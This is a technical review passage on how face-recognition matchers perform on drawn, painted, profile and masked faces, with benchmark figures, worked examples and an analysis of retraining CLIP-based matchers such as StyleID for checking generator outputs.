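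Yun and colleagues' retrained matcher accepted 89% of the pairs at the same FPR, so most of the 38% that ArcFace still missed probably weren't due to details the artists left out. Some of the improvement may come from matching hair or pose, if the artists copied those from the photographs too.

Yun and colleagues also searched the collection for the closest matches to a given picture. ArcFace was right 73% of the time when the search started from a photograph, but only 51% when it started from a sketch, even though two sketches share a medium. One possible reason is that comparing two sketches combines the errors in both. If every drawing has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the person's photograph, and the errors in different drawings are unrelated, two drawings of the same person have a similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Another possible reason is that a sketch resembles strangers drawn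 in the same style.

The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither accounts for the results from CLIP, which was right 14% of the time with photographs and 65% with sketches. For a check based on ArcFace, though, the result is a reason to use photographs as references, even when checking drawings.

### Painted portraits

No photographs exist of most people painted before the nineteenth century, so researchers have to compare one painting with another. *ArtFace* (Poh, George and Marcel, 2025) used 766 paintings of 210 sitters, with a fifth of the sitters kept for testing. AntelopeV2, the version of ArcFace common in practical systems, accepted 55.1% of same-sitter pairs at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) and 29.9% at 0.1%. A commercial matcher did slightly better, at 58.1% and 34.3%. Combining AntelopeV2 with versions of AntelopeV2 and CLIP that the researchers had adapted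 to paintings gave the best result at a 1% FPR, 65.9%.

An earlier project at the University of California, Riverside, used hand-designed measurements instead of a neural network. Srinivasan, Rudolph and Roy-Chowdhury, in *Computerized Face Recognition in Renaissance Portrait Art*, worked with about 271 portraits of known people from the fifteenth to the early eighteenth century, including sculptures and death masks. They compared the texture around 22 points on the face and 11 distances, such as the width of the nose, and combined the results:

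$$\text{score}=0.55\,s+0.45\,e^{-5d}$$

Here *s* is the average similarity of the texture around the points, and *d* is the straight-line distance between the two lists of 11 measurements. Pairs showing the same sitter scored 0.725 on average (standard deviation 0.043), while pairs showing different sitters averaged 0.593 (standard deviation 0.052).

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, as Srinivasan and colleagues assumed, the method accepts about 60% of same-sitter pairs at a 1% FPR. AntelopeV2 achieved a similar result on different portraits ten years later. The 60% estimate is probably too high, because the researchers removed outliers before they calculated the averages and standard deviations.

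They also allowed the answer "no decision". They tested at the 5% level whether a score was plausible for the same sitter, and did the same for different sitters. With their figures, both are plausible for scores between about 0.64 and 0.69, a range that would include about 22% of same-sitter pairs and 15% of different-sitter pairs. An output check could send such cases to a person instead of forcing a yes or no.

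The project's best-known identifications may be right, but they can't be counted as successes when measuring accuracy, because nobody knows the right answers. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a disputed portrait of Mary, Queen of Scots with eight accepted ones and called the support "almost startling". Four comparisons gave a match and four gave no decision. A possible early portrait of Galileo matched the three accepted portraits closest to it in date. *On Galileo's self-portrait Mentioned by Thomas Salusbury* (2023) reports that the project also rejected the only portrait believed to show Anne Boleyn and identified her in one previously thought to show Jane Seymour.

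### How an artist's habits make two sitters look alike

Suppose a matcher compares ten features. Two portraits of the same sitter by different painters agree on six of them, and portraits of two strangers by different painters agree on two. If a painter gives every sitter the same nose, mouth, chin and brow, his portraits of two strangers agree on those four features. If the other six match at the usual one-in-five rate for strangers, the portraits agree on about one more, for a total of about five. The gap between a true match and a false one shrinks from four features to about one.

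In *Quantitative Modeling of Artist Styles in Renaissance Face Portraiture*, Srinivasan, Roy-Chowdhury and colleagues found that portraits of different sitters by the same artist scored higher for similarity than portraits of different sitters by different artists, but lower than portraits of the same sitter by different artists. For example, the height of the nose and the corner of the mouth hardly varied across about 20 works by the Dutch painter Van Mierevelt.

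To find such habits, the researchers divided the portraits into two groups, compared the average of each feature, and then shuffled the values between the groups many times. They counted a feature as constant if the shuffled groups often differed by more than the original ones. On average, 18% of features were constant across one artist's portraits of different sitters, and 36% across different artists' portraits of one sitter.

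These percentages aren't fully comparable, because in this test a failure to find a difference counts as evidence that there is none. Differences are harder to find in small groups, and the groups showing a single sitter had only five to eight portraits, while the groups for two of the artists had about 20. The smaller samples may therefore make a sitter's features look more constant than they are.

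In their later work, Srinivasan and colleagues first selected features that separated matches from non-matches, then gave more weight to those that an artist treated consistently. The selection step may be why the method improved their results, even though a nose that looks the same on every sitter can't help to tell them apart.

Their other safeguard, which is easier to justify, was to compare the disputed portrait with portraits of other people, by the same artist where possible. If it seemed to match those people as well, they made no decision. Poh and colleagues' false matches show why this is useful. They typically involved similar-looking sitters painted in a similar style or by the same artist. Others arose because artists had based their work on earlier portraits.

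A generator's anime style can have the same effect as a painter's habits because it gives many people the same eyes and nose. An output check could use the same safeguard by having a generator draw a few strangers in that style. If those drawings also score highly against a watchlist photograph, the original picture's high score is weak evidence that it shows the person in the photograph.

Modelling an artist's habits requires many works by that artist, and these are often unavailable. Gupta, Mithun and colleagues write in *Deep Learning Based Identity Verification in Renaissance Portraits* that earlier methods often failed to settle a sitter's identity because styles varied and data was scarce. Image generators ease this shortage because they can produce as many examples of a style as a tester needs.

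### Recovering a photograph from a portrait

Shiri, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Identity-preserving Face Recovery from Stylized Portraits*, trained a neural network to turn a stylized portrait into a front-facing photographic face. They made the training portraits by stylizing photographs in three styles, so the correct photograph was always known. The network compresses the portrait into a set of features while correcting its position and angle, then builds a photograph from those features. Three penalties guide the training.

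The first penalty is the squared difference between each pixel of the result and the same pixel of the real photograph. Used alone, it makes faces too smooth. Suppose a portrait fits two people equally well, one with a dark wrinkle at one pixel (brightness 0) and one with smooth skin there (brightness 10). The guess *b* that minimizes the average penalty, (*b*² + (*b* − 10)²)/2, is 5, a faint wrinkle that neither person has.

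The second penalty comes from another network that learns to tell real photographs from reconstructions. It discourages the faint wrinkle, because real skin seldom looks like that, so the reconstruction has to show either a clear wrinkle or none. Shiri and colleagues found that with these two penalties alone, the reconstructions contained random marks that looked like wrinkles and other facial details.

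The third penalty uses FaceNet, a face matcher, to compare the reconstruction with the real photograph. In Shiri and colleagues' examples, this brings the result closer to the real face. But the real photograph is available only during training, so when the network later receives a portrait of an unknown person, it can only fill the gaps with details that are likely given its training faces.

Reconstruction can therefore help a matcher when a drawing contains the identifying details in another form, as the computed colour sketches do. When the details are missing, it can give a wrong match a high score. Suppose a simple portrait fits ten people on a watchlist equally well, and each scores about 0.35. The network has to produce one particular face, which might score 0.7 with one of the ten and 0.2 with the others. The match now looks convincing, but it has only a one in ten chance of being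 right.

Shiri and colleagues' network always produces the same result from the same portrait, so running it again wouldn't reveal which details it filled in. A network that can produce several different reconstructions would be safer. If the nose changes from one reconstruction to the next, the portrait didn't determine its shape, and a match that depends on the nose should count for little. Anyone reviewing the match should also see the original portrait, because a reconstructed photograph doesn't show which details the network filled in.

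## Profile views and partly hidden faces

A portrait in full profile shows one eye, one cheek and half the mouth. A surgical mask hides the nose, mouth and chin, and sunglasses hide the eyes. A hand or a lock of hair can cover almost any part of the face. People can often recognize someone they know from the parts that still show, so an output check has to handle these pictures too.

Turning the head also disrupts alignment. When a head turns by an angle θ, distances across the face shrink to cos θ times their frontal length, while vertical distances stay the same. Suppose a face has eyes 64 mm apart and a mouth 50 mm wide, 70 mm below the eyes. At 60 degrees, the eyes appear only 32 mm apart and the mouth 25 mm wide. Alignment can't undo this because it doesn't stretch the picture sideways. The scaling that brings the eyes and the corners of the mouth closest to their usual positions enlarges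 the face by about 14%, which leaves the eyes only 37 mm apart and puts the mouth 80 mm below them. In full profile, one eye and one corner of the mouth disappear, so the software has to estimate their positions or alignment fails. A mask hides three of the five points that ArcFace uses (the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), and sunglasses hide the other two.

The change in the embedding causes both kinds of error. *Pose Robust Face Recognition* (Cao, 2018) shows a strong matcher of the time failing to match frontal and profile photographs of the same person, while readily matching profiles of different people. A simple model shows how one change can do both. Suppose the embedding of an uncovered face has length 1 and depends only on identity, with different people's embeddings at right angles. A mask shrinks the identity part to length 0.8 and adds a part of length 0.6 that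 is the same for every masked face and at right angles to everyone's identity part. The total length is still 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

| Pictures compared | Similarity, same person | Similarity, different people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither masked | 1 | 0 |
| One masked | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both masked | 1 | 0.36 |

If only one picture is masked, the right person's score falls and strangers' scores don't change. If both are masked, the matcher scores strangers as more alike because they share a mask. The same reasoning applies to two profile views, which share a pose.

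### Frontal and profile photographs

The usual test for matching profile views is Celebrities in Frontal-Profile (CFP). According to *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), it has 7,000 pairs of one frontal and one profile photograph, and half of the pairs show the same person. In the original study, Sengupta and colleagues' *Frontal to Profile Face Verification in the Wild*, people judged 96.24% of frontal pairs and 94.57% of frontal-profile pairs correctly. A deep-learning matcher did about as well as people on the frontal pairs but got only 84.91% of the frontal-profile pairs right. Every matcher's accuracy fell by more than 10% when one face was in profile.

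Matchers have since surpassed those human results. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) lists several with accuracies between 98.85% and 99.10% on the frontal-profile pairs, including versions of ArcFace and AdaFace built on newer networks. In a test of 7,000 pairs, errors have fallen from more than 1,000 to between about 60 and 80. The recent matchers differ by fewer than 20 pairs, which probably doesn't mean much.

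These accuracies are a poor guide to how an output check would perform. An accuracy of 99.1% means 63 errors. If all of them were misses, the true positive rate would be 98.2% and the false positive rate zero. If all were false matches, the false positive rate would be 1.8%, which would produce far too many false matches when checking against a long watchlist. With only 3,500 different-person pairs, the test also can't measure a false positive rate as low as one in 100,000. Developers also usually run such benchmarks on their own matchers.

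Other tests suggest that profiles are still difficult, so a developer who reads only the CFP results could be misled. In *Is Pose Really Solved?*, Pal and colleagues found that methods which did well on a collection of everyday photographs did much worse on Multi-PIE, an older collection taken under controlled conditions with extreme angles. The more recent *2D-3D Attention and Entropy for Pose Robust 2D Facial Recognition* (2025) tested its method on FaceScape, a collection of 3D face scans and photographs. At a 1% false positive rate, the method's true positive rate was about 18 percentage points lower for profiles than for frontal views, and a competing method's was about 24 points lower. Neither method is among the matchers with near-perfect CFP scores, so some of the gap may be due to the methods.

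### NIST's tests with face masks

In 2020, when the pandemic made masks common, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how covering a face affects recognition. Its researchers digitally added masks to photographs of travellers entering the United States and compared these with unmasked photographs from the same people's immigration applications. They used 6.2 million images of about a million people. Because they tested the same photographs with and without the masks, any difference in the results came from the masks.

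*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested 89 matchers that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, by the same authors, added 65 newer ones. The rates in the table are for a false positive rate of one in 100,000, far stricter than the 1% that Yun and colleagues used for cartoons.

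| Share of same-person pairs missed | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate matchers, no mask | 0.3% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Most accurate matchers, masked | About 5% | 2.4–5% |
| Many others that missed under 1% without a mask, masked | 20–50% | 10–40% |

The best matchers still recognized about 95% of people when the largest mask hid around 70% of the face. The amount of face visible is therefore a poor guide to how recognizable someone is, since the eyes and brows evidently contain much of the identifying information.

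A matcher's accuracy on bare faces is also a poor guide to its accuracy on covered ones. Ngan (2020) gives two examples from before the pandemic. One matcher missed 0.4% of people without masks and 2.4% with them. Another missed 1% without masks but 43% with them.

In those few months, the median miss rate on masked faces fell by about a quarter, and a few developers cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten. Higher masks caused more misses. For the median new matcher, a mask below the nose multiplied misses by about 6, a normally worn mask by 20 and one reaching almost to the eyes by 30. For the older matchers, the factors were 10, 25 and 36. Black masks also caused more errors than light-blue ones for many matchers, and Ngan and colleagues did not know why. Some matchers failed at an earlier stage and produced embeddings for almost none of the masked pictures.

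The false matches followed the pattern in the simple model. When only one picture showed a mask, the false positive rate usually fell slightly. When both did, most matchers made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, although many also missed fewer true matches. An output check should therefore use unmasked reference photographs where possible, even to recognize masked people.

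These tests are six years old, and current matchers may well do better. They also covered an easy version of the problem, in which the travellers were mostly looking at the camera, the masks were a single flat colour, and each image was compared with one known reference rather than a watchlist. NIST didn't test sunglasses or other eyewear, which would hide the region that the best matchers presumably relied on.

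### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train the matcher on covered faces, but suitable photographs are scarce. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) reports that collections showing the same people with and without masks are very rare, and that collections with several types of covering per person are rarer still. The paper's matcher, designed for masked faces, adjusts its threshold for each picture according to an estimate of how covered the face is. Most people in the training data wore only one type of mask, and the labels recorded only whether a mask was present, so the estimates all fell between 0.43 and 0.52 and the threshold moved by only 3–4%. Developers can paint masks onto ordinary photographs, as NIST did, but painted masks have no folds or shadows, and a matcher trained on them may do worse on real ones.

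Another approach is to compare only what is visible. Ngan and colleagues outline how this could work with masks:

1. Store two embeddings of each unmasked reference photograph, one of the whole face and one of the region around the eyes.
2. Check whether the new picture shows a mask.
3. If it does, compare only the eye regions. Otherwise, compare the whole faces.

Pal and colleagues do something similar for turned heads by ignoring the half of the face that is partly out of sight. They report very accurate results on CFP, though the matcher has less evidence to tell similar people apart. Drawings carry an additional risk because anime usually enlarges the eyes, so a check that uses only the eyes of a masked character relies on the part of the face that the style has changed most.

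A service can also store photographs of each person from several angles. *A survey of facial recognition techniques* (2026) treats this as one of the two main ways to deal with pose. A selfie video like the one YouTube collects could supply the extra views, and most celebrities have been photographed from every side. In *Pose Aware Face Recognition*, Masi and colleagues (2016) go further and train separate networks for frontal, half-profile and full-profile views, which takes more computing and training data.

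Adding reference photographs increases the chance of a false match. Suppose a watchlist has 10,000 people and each comparison has a one in 100,000 chance of a false match. With one photograph per person, a picture of a stranger has about a 10% chance of matching somebody. With five photographs per person, the chance is 39% if the comparisons are independent. It would be lower in practice because photographs of one person resemble one another. But profile references would also match strangers in profile more often than frontal references would, for the same reason that masked faces match other masked faces more often. A service that adds profile references should measure the false positive rate for those references separately and may need a higher threshold for them.

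The remaining option is to fill in what the picture doesn't show. For a profile, software can generate a frontal view and pass it to an ordinary matcher. *PF-cpGAN* (2020) warns that these generated views contain artifacts caused by coverings and facial expressions, and that suitable pairs of training photographs are hard to get. It converts frontal and profile faces into a common space instead. *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization* (2025) also avoids generating a picture, by turning the profile's features into frontal ones.

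Filling in half a face from the other half is fairly safe because faces are roughly symmetrical, though it would miss a scar on the hidden cheek. Filling in a mouth behind a mask is much riskier because many mouths fit the same pair of eyes. The result may be a convincing match with a stranger, as with photographs reconstructed from simple portraits. Filling in features instead of pictures doesn't remove this risk, and a reviewer can't judge by looking at features whether the guess is reasonable.

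### Drawings of turned or covered faces

Nobody appears to have published error rates for face matchers on generated cartoons in which the face is also turned or covered. Yun and colleagues excluded photographs with strongly turned heads to make the viewers' judgments more reliable, so their true positive rates don't cover this case. They acknowledge that their matcher may be less reliable when the pose is extreme or the face is partly covered.

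The StyleID study's comparison of rendered heads from 14 viewpoints combined pose with style. Stylization roughly halved ArcFace's average similarity between views, but the study's own matcher, StyleID, scored 0.80 for realistic heads and 0.83 for stylized ones. These scores don't show that StyleID can tell people apart, because the test only compared each head with itself. A matcher that gave every face the same embedding would have scored a perfect 1. The test also didn't compare stylized heads with photographs, as an output check would.

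The closest test of covered drawings used hand-drawn sketches by artists. In *Mind the Gap* (2026, first published in a journal in 2024), Niu, Li and colleagues matched these sketches with photographs from a collection of 1,194 people. They trained their method, MarrNet, on 200 of the people and tested it on most of the rest. When nothing was covered, MarrNet ranked the right person first in 82.5% of searches, compared with 57.9% for a matcher based on VGG-Face, the older network trained on photographs.

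They then covered parts of the sketches and photographs with white squares, using 100 random positions for each picture. They tested each method only on the pairs it had matched when nothing was covered, so every method started at 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell as the squares grew. With squares 30% as wide as the picture, which cover 9% of its area, MarrNet was already more than 10% ahead of the competing methods. It also did better when the researchers covered the faces with masks.

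In another test, the researchers kept the faces unchanged but replaced the hair and surroundings in a fifth of the photographs with somebody else's. MarrNet again led by more than 10%. One competing method, which converts between sketches and photographs before matching, was about a third as accurate as the VGG-Face matcher.

Niu and colleagues explain these results with the thin-ice hypothesis. A sketch differs from a photograph more in the face than in the hair and forehead, so a matcher that handles sketches badly comes to rely on the hair and forehead. Their maps of which parts of a picture influenced each method support this. Such a matcher might lose little accuracy when a mask covers the mouth of a sketched face, because it was hardly using the mouth. A new hairstyle could reduce its accuracy far more, even though the whole face is visible.

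This is one reason a developer can't estimate the acceptance rate for masked cartoons by multiplying the separate rates for masks and cartoons. If a matcher accepts 80% of masked photographs and 60% of unmasked cartoons, multiplying gives 48%. But that assumes a mask reduces matches by the same proportion in cartoons as in photographs, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. The scores below are invented and use a threshold of 0.4.

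| Person | Photograph | Masked photograph | Cartoon | Masked cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fatima | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For Emil, the mask and the style each lower the score by 0.2. The matcher accepts him with either change alone but not with both. If everyone were like Emil, multiplying the two acceptance rates would predict that the matcher accepts 100% of masked cartoons, but it would accept none. Fatima's cartoon fails because the artist drew her mouth far too small. The mask hides the mouth, so her masked cartoon scores higher than the unmasked one. If everyone were like Fatima, multiplying would predict that the matcher accepts 0% of masked cartoons, but it would accept all of them.

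The published figures also come from different matchers at different false positive rates, so multiplying them would give a number with no clear meaning. Multiplying is valid if someone measures the second rate on the drawings that passed the first test, as Niu and colleagues did. If MarrNet kept 80% of its correct matches after part of each face was covered, it would find at least 0.825 × 0.8, or 66%, of all the people.

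A tester could easily check the effect of masks by painting them onto the cartoons in Yun and colleagues' benchmark, much as NIST did with photographs, and running the matchers again. Viewers would have to judge the masked cartoons afresh, since a mask can hide a likeness from people too. The test would also need masked cartoons of different people, to show how often the matchers wrongly treat two people as the same person. Turned heads would take more work because a finished drawing shows a face from only one angle. The tester would have to generate each person from several angles in the same style and have viewers confirm the likeness in every view.

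## Retraining the matcher on stylized faces

If a likeness scores no higher than many strangers, a threshold low enough to catch it will also match those strangers. ArcFace missed nearly two thirds of the likenesses from unseen generators because their scores were that low. To catch them, a developer has to change how the matcher ranks faces, and the obvious way is to train it on drawn faces.

Retraining the matcher takes many drawings of thousands of people, far more than artists could supply, so the two main projects used image generators. But generators don't always preserve a likeness. If a picture labeled as Anna looks like somebody else, training pushes the matcher to connect Anna with a stranger's face, or to recognize her by something else the generator kept from her photograph, such as her hair.

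In *Stylized-Face*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated pictures and cleaned them with a partly automated process meant to ensure that they still showed the right people. Their dataset has 4.6 million images of 62,000 people, not much smaller than ArcFace's main training set, which has 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people.

Yun and colleagues selected generator settings instead of individual pictures. For each generator and style, they kept only the one or two stylization strengths at which viewers had recognized people best, answering correctly about 90% of the time or more. Applying these settings to 4,073 people gave 55 pictures of each, or about 224,000 in all. Because some correct answers are lucky guesses, up to a fifth of the pictures from a setting near the 90% cutoff may be poor likenesses.

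Cleaning individual pictures could remove these, but if the automated part relies on a face matcher, it will discard drawings that people recognize and the matcher doesn't, which are the ones the training needs most.

The pictures of each person in Yun and colleagues' set also vary little. Three generators with ten styles each, at one or two strengths, account for all 55 pictures of a person, so the researchers apparently used one photograph per person. All of Anna's cartoons may therefore share that photograph's pose, expression or hairstyle, and the matcher can learn to recognize her partly by those.

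Peng and colleagues report that training on their dataset raised the TPR on stylized faces by 15.9% at an FPR of one in 10,000. For generation methods absent from the training data, the gain was 13.3% at an FPR of one in 1,000. Their abstract doesn't include the starting rates or specify whether the gains are in percentage points or relative to those rates. If the original matcher accepted 50% of the likenesses, a 15.9% gain would bring that to about 66% in the first case and 58% in the second. The two gains were also measured at different FPRs, so their similar size doesn't show that the training works almost as well for new generation methods as for familiar ones.

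### How StyleID learns

StyleID starts from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, according to Poh and colleagues. CLIP embeds the content of the whole picture and separates people poorly. On unseen people in Yun and colleagues' benchmark, it accepted only 26% of the likenesses at a 1% false positive rate. But its training covered far more kinds of picture than a face matcher's, and Yun and colleagues expected this to help with drawings.

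They left CLIP's own numbers fixed and added small trainable layers, a method called *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). Where the network multiplies its data by a matrix *W*, LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose *W* has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million numbers. Yun and colleagues used a *rank* of 8, so *B* would have 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and *A* would have 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they would hold 16,384 numbers, under 2% as many as *W*. Training so few numbers can adjust what CLIP already computes, but it leaves limited room to memorize 4,073 people.

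Three losses guide the training:

$$L = L_{\text{margin}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{contrast}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first is ArcFace's angular margin loss, with the same margin but a scale of 32 instead of 64.

The second, a *supervised contrastive loss*, compares pictures with one another instead of with each person's centre. Each training step uses 112 pictures, two each of 56 people, so every picture has one partner and 110 strangers. For picture *i* with partner *p*, the loss is

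$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The embeddings *z* have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. The sum runs over the partner and all the strangers. A smaller *temperature* τ makes the loss depend more on the most similar strangers.

In an invented example with τ = 0.1, the partner has a similarity of 0.6, one lookalike has 0.5 and the other 109 strangers have 0. The loss is 0.49, and the lookalike adds more to the sum than the other strangers combined. Lowering the lookalike's similarity to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.25, while raising the partner's to 0.8 instead reduces it to 0.08. The partner may show the same person in a completely different style, so this loss rewards the network for ignoring style.

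The third loss keeps the new embedding *z* close to the embedding *z*⁰ that the original CLIP gives the same picture. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle φ between them:

$$\|z-z^0\|^2 = 2-2\cos\varphi$$

An angle of 60 degrees gives a loss of 1, which the weight of 0.1 reduces to 0.1. This mild penalty is meant to stop the network from overfitting to the new pictures and losing what CLIP had learned.

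Training took 30,000 steps on a single graphics card, and the network processed each picture about 15 times. Yun and colleagues removed the first two losses one at a time to find out what each contributes.

| Version | TPR at 1% FPR, unseen people | TPR at 1% FPR, artists' sketches | Accuracy at 0.4, unseen people | Accuracy at 0.4, artists' sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the margin loss | 86.7% | 87.7% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
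| Without the contrastive loss | 89.9% | 83.5% | 90.4% | 71.6% |
| StyleID | 90.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% | 73.9% |

The contrastive loss makes little difference on generated pictures of new people, but it adds about five percentage points on artists' sketches. The margin loss adds more on the generated pictures, but it lowers the scores of sketches so much that a threshold of 0.4 becomes far too high. If half the pairs show the same person and there are few false matches, StyleID accepts about 48% of the sketches at 0.4, while the version without the margin loss accepts about 86%. Yun and colleagues attribute the difference to the threshold, and the TPRs support this explanation. Still, a developer who keeps the threshold at 0.4 would do better with the version without the margin loss.

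They didn't test the most distinctive part of their method, using human recognition to select the training pictures. A direct test would train the same network on an equal number of pictures with randomly chosen strengths. Their results show that training on generated drawings helps, but not how much the viewers' judgments contributed.

### Results on unfamiliar pictures

The next table gives TPRs at a 1% FPR, except in the last column, which estimates the share of likenesses that StyleID accepts at the usual threshold of 0.4. The estimate uses the same assumptions as before.

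| Test pictures | ArcFace | Stylized-Face method, rebuilt | StyleID | StyleID at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen people | 76.5% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 81% |
| Unseen styles | 85.1% | 86.2% | 92.6% | 87% |
| Unseen generators | 37.2% | 50.3% | 74.4% | 53% |
| Artists' sketches | 61.9% | 48.4% | 88.9% | 48% |

StyleID cuts the miss rate on unseen generators from 63% to 26%, the largest improvement in the table. That is still more than twice its miss rate on unseen people, whose pictures came from generators it had trained on, and about the same as the original ArcFace's miss rate on those generators. New generators appear all the time, so a service that uses StyleID should expect it to recognize closer to 74% of likenesses than 90% whenever users switch to one.

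The sketches are a useful test because StyleID learned only from generated pictures. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that such pictures may not capture the variety of real art, yet StyleID did almost as well on the artists' drawings as on generated cartoons of new people. The sketch collection comes from an earlier project by members of the same group, though none of the people in it appear in the training data. ArcFace is also a weak comparison here, since the AntelopeV2 version accepted 76.3% of the sketches, which roughly halves StyleID's lead.

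The comparison with Peng and colleagues' method is limited because Yun and colleagues could not obtain its code or data. They rebuilt the method from its description and trained it on their own dataset, which had about a twentieth as many images and a fifteenth as many people as the original. The results suggest that StyleID learns more from that dataset than the rebuilt method does, but they can't show how StyleID would compare with a matcher trained on the 4.6 million images.

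All these rates are at an FPR of one in 100, which is lax for a watchlist. On unseen people, StyleID's TPR fell to 84.8% at an FPR of one in 1,000 and 83.2% at one in 10,000. Its lead over ArcFace didn't shrink at these stricter FPRs, though the benchmark is too small to measure performance at one in 10,000 reliably.

When Yun and colleagues searched the sketch collection, StyleID was right 85% of the time when the search started from a photograph and 70% when it started from a sketch. They claim a lead of 10–20% in both searches, but StyleID was only about five percentage points ahead of CLIP when the search started from a sketch.

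The researchers also ran a small pilot with Flux.1 Kontext, an image editor that StyleID hadn't trained on. Fifteen people saw 20 photographs, each with two stylized versions, and chose the version that better preserved the person's identity. StyleID's scores agreed with their choices 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores therefore give some indication of how good a likeness is, but a service shouldn't treat a small difference between two scores as meaningful.

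### Starting from CLIP or from a face matcher

Teaching CLIP about faces seems wasteful when ArcFace already recognizes them. Yun and colleagues tested this by training several models on the same stylized pictures. For the face matchers, they retrained either the last layers or the whole network. The table gives TPRs at a 1% FPR before and after training.

| Starting model | Unseen people, before | Unseen people, after | Artists' sketches, before | Artists' sketches, after |
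|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, last layers | 76.5% | 83.9% | 61.9% | 56.0% |
| ArcFace, whole network | 76.5% | 84.0% | 61.9% | 63.0% |
| AdaFace, last layers | 78.4% | 82.5% | 69.9% | 56.9% |
| AdaFace, whole network | 78.4% | 84.9% | 69.9% | 60.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 17.4% | 87.3% | 15.9% | 87.8% |
| CLIP (StyleID) | 25.6% | 90.2% | 49.7% | 88.9% |

Yun and colleagues write that every model benefited from the training, but AdaFace became clearly worse on sketches, and so did ArcFace when they retrained only its last layers. The face matchers apparently learned the three generators' drawing styles and lost some of their ability to handle others. SigLIP2 went from almost useless to nearly as good as StyleID. A model's performance before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform afterward.

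Yun and colleagues say this is because face matchers depend on cues that artists disrupt, while CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from pictures of every kind. But they trained every model with the same learning rate and number of steps, which may have suited CLIP best, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. StyleID is also a large network, but its size probably doesn't explain the whole result, since a version based on a smaller CLIP still beat ArcFace and AdaFace on every measure. The smaller version needs about a twentieth of the computation, which makes it a realistic option for a service that has to check every image.

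A recent competition offers evidence about how to adapt CLIP. Teams trained StyleID's type of CLIP model to recognize faces in photographs, using only generated photographs (Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026, *IJCB-AFMFR 2026*). One track allowed 250,000 images of 5,000 people, close to the amount Yun and colleagues had. The table shows that track's results on IJB-C, a demanding benchmark of real faces.

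| What the training changed | TPR at an FPR of 1 in 10,000 | TPR at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original CLIP) | 44.7% | 25.2% |
| Final layer only | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Added LoRA layers, rank 16 | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Added LoRA layers, rank 1,024 | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| Whole network | 86.1% | 60.5% |

Yun and colleagues seem to have been right to keep CLIP fixed for a dataset of this size, since retraining the whole network gave the best results only in the other track, which had 12 times as many images. Their rank of 8 may be too low, because the higher rank did better in the competition, though the entries also differed in other settings. The last row suggests that Yun and colleagues' 1% figures may not show how well a method works at lower rates. Retraining the whole network is almost as good as adding layers of rank 16 at one in 10,000, but 16 percentage points worse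 at one in 100,000.

With much less data, CLIP may not catch up with a face matcher. Poh and colleagues used LoRA to adapt CLIP to historical paintings, training on about 126 sitters. CLIP's TPR rose from 33.2% to 43.5% at a 1% FPR and from 8.4% to 17.8% at 0.1%, but the face matcher AntelopeV2, without retraining, was more than ten percentage points ahead at both FPRs. A developer with drawings of a hundred people would probably do better to keep the face matcher and add CLIP to it, as Poh and colleagues did in their best system.

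A matcher retrained from CLIP also inherits CLIP's uneven accuracy across ethnic groups. Chettaoui and colleagues tested pairs of photographs from four groups. The original CLIP's error rate ranged from 21% for white pairs to 31% for Indian pairs. For the most accurate model, it ranged from 5% for white pairs to 10% for Asian pairs. Error rates fell for every group, but the ratio of the highest to the lowest grew from 1.5 to 2.1. Yun and colleagues don't report StyleID's results by group.

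### Photographs and an independent test

Most services receive photorealistic images as well as drawings, so a matcher retrained for drawings should stay nearly as accurate on photographs. StyleID loses some accuracy on them. On LFW, a standard photograph collection, it accepted 95.3% of same-person pairs at a 1% false positive rate, while ArcFace accepted 99.7%. At a threshold of 0.3, StyleID misjudged 2.5% of all pairs, ten times as many as ArcFace.

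Yun and colleagues call this competitive and say they didn't design StyleID to replace face matchers on photographs. But LFW is an easy test on which good matchers make almost no mistakes, so the loss could be larger on harder photographs. CLIP itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because the rank-16 network in the competition's smaller track got 99.1% of LFW pairs right after training on photographic faces. Adding photographs to StyleID's training might recover much of the loss, though nobody appears to have tried it.

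Dai and colleagues independently tested StyleID on anime pictures of 50 people. For each matcher, they set the threshold using photographs of different people and kept it for the anime pictures. They also retrained a copy of ArcFace on 7,200 anime pictures of 400 other people, all made with InstantID. A second group of test pictures came from PhotoMaker, PuLID and InfiniteYou, three other generators that make pictures of a person from a supplied photograph.

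| Test pictures | Measure | ArcFace | ArcFace, retrained | StyleID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | Right person ranked first | 94.9% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| InstantID | TPR at 1 in 10,000 | 75.5% | 77.9% | 37.5% |
| Three other generators | Right person ranked first | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Three other generators | TPR at 1 in 10,000 | 52.3% | 32.3% | 25.1% |

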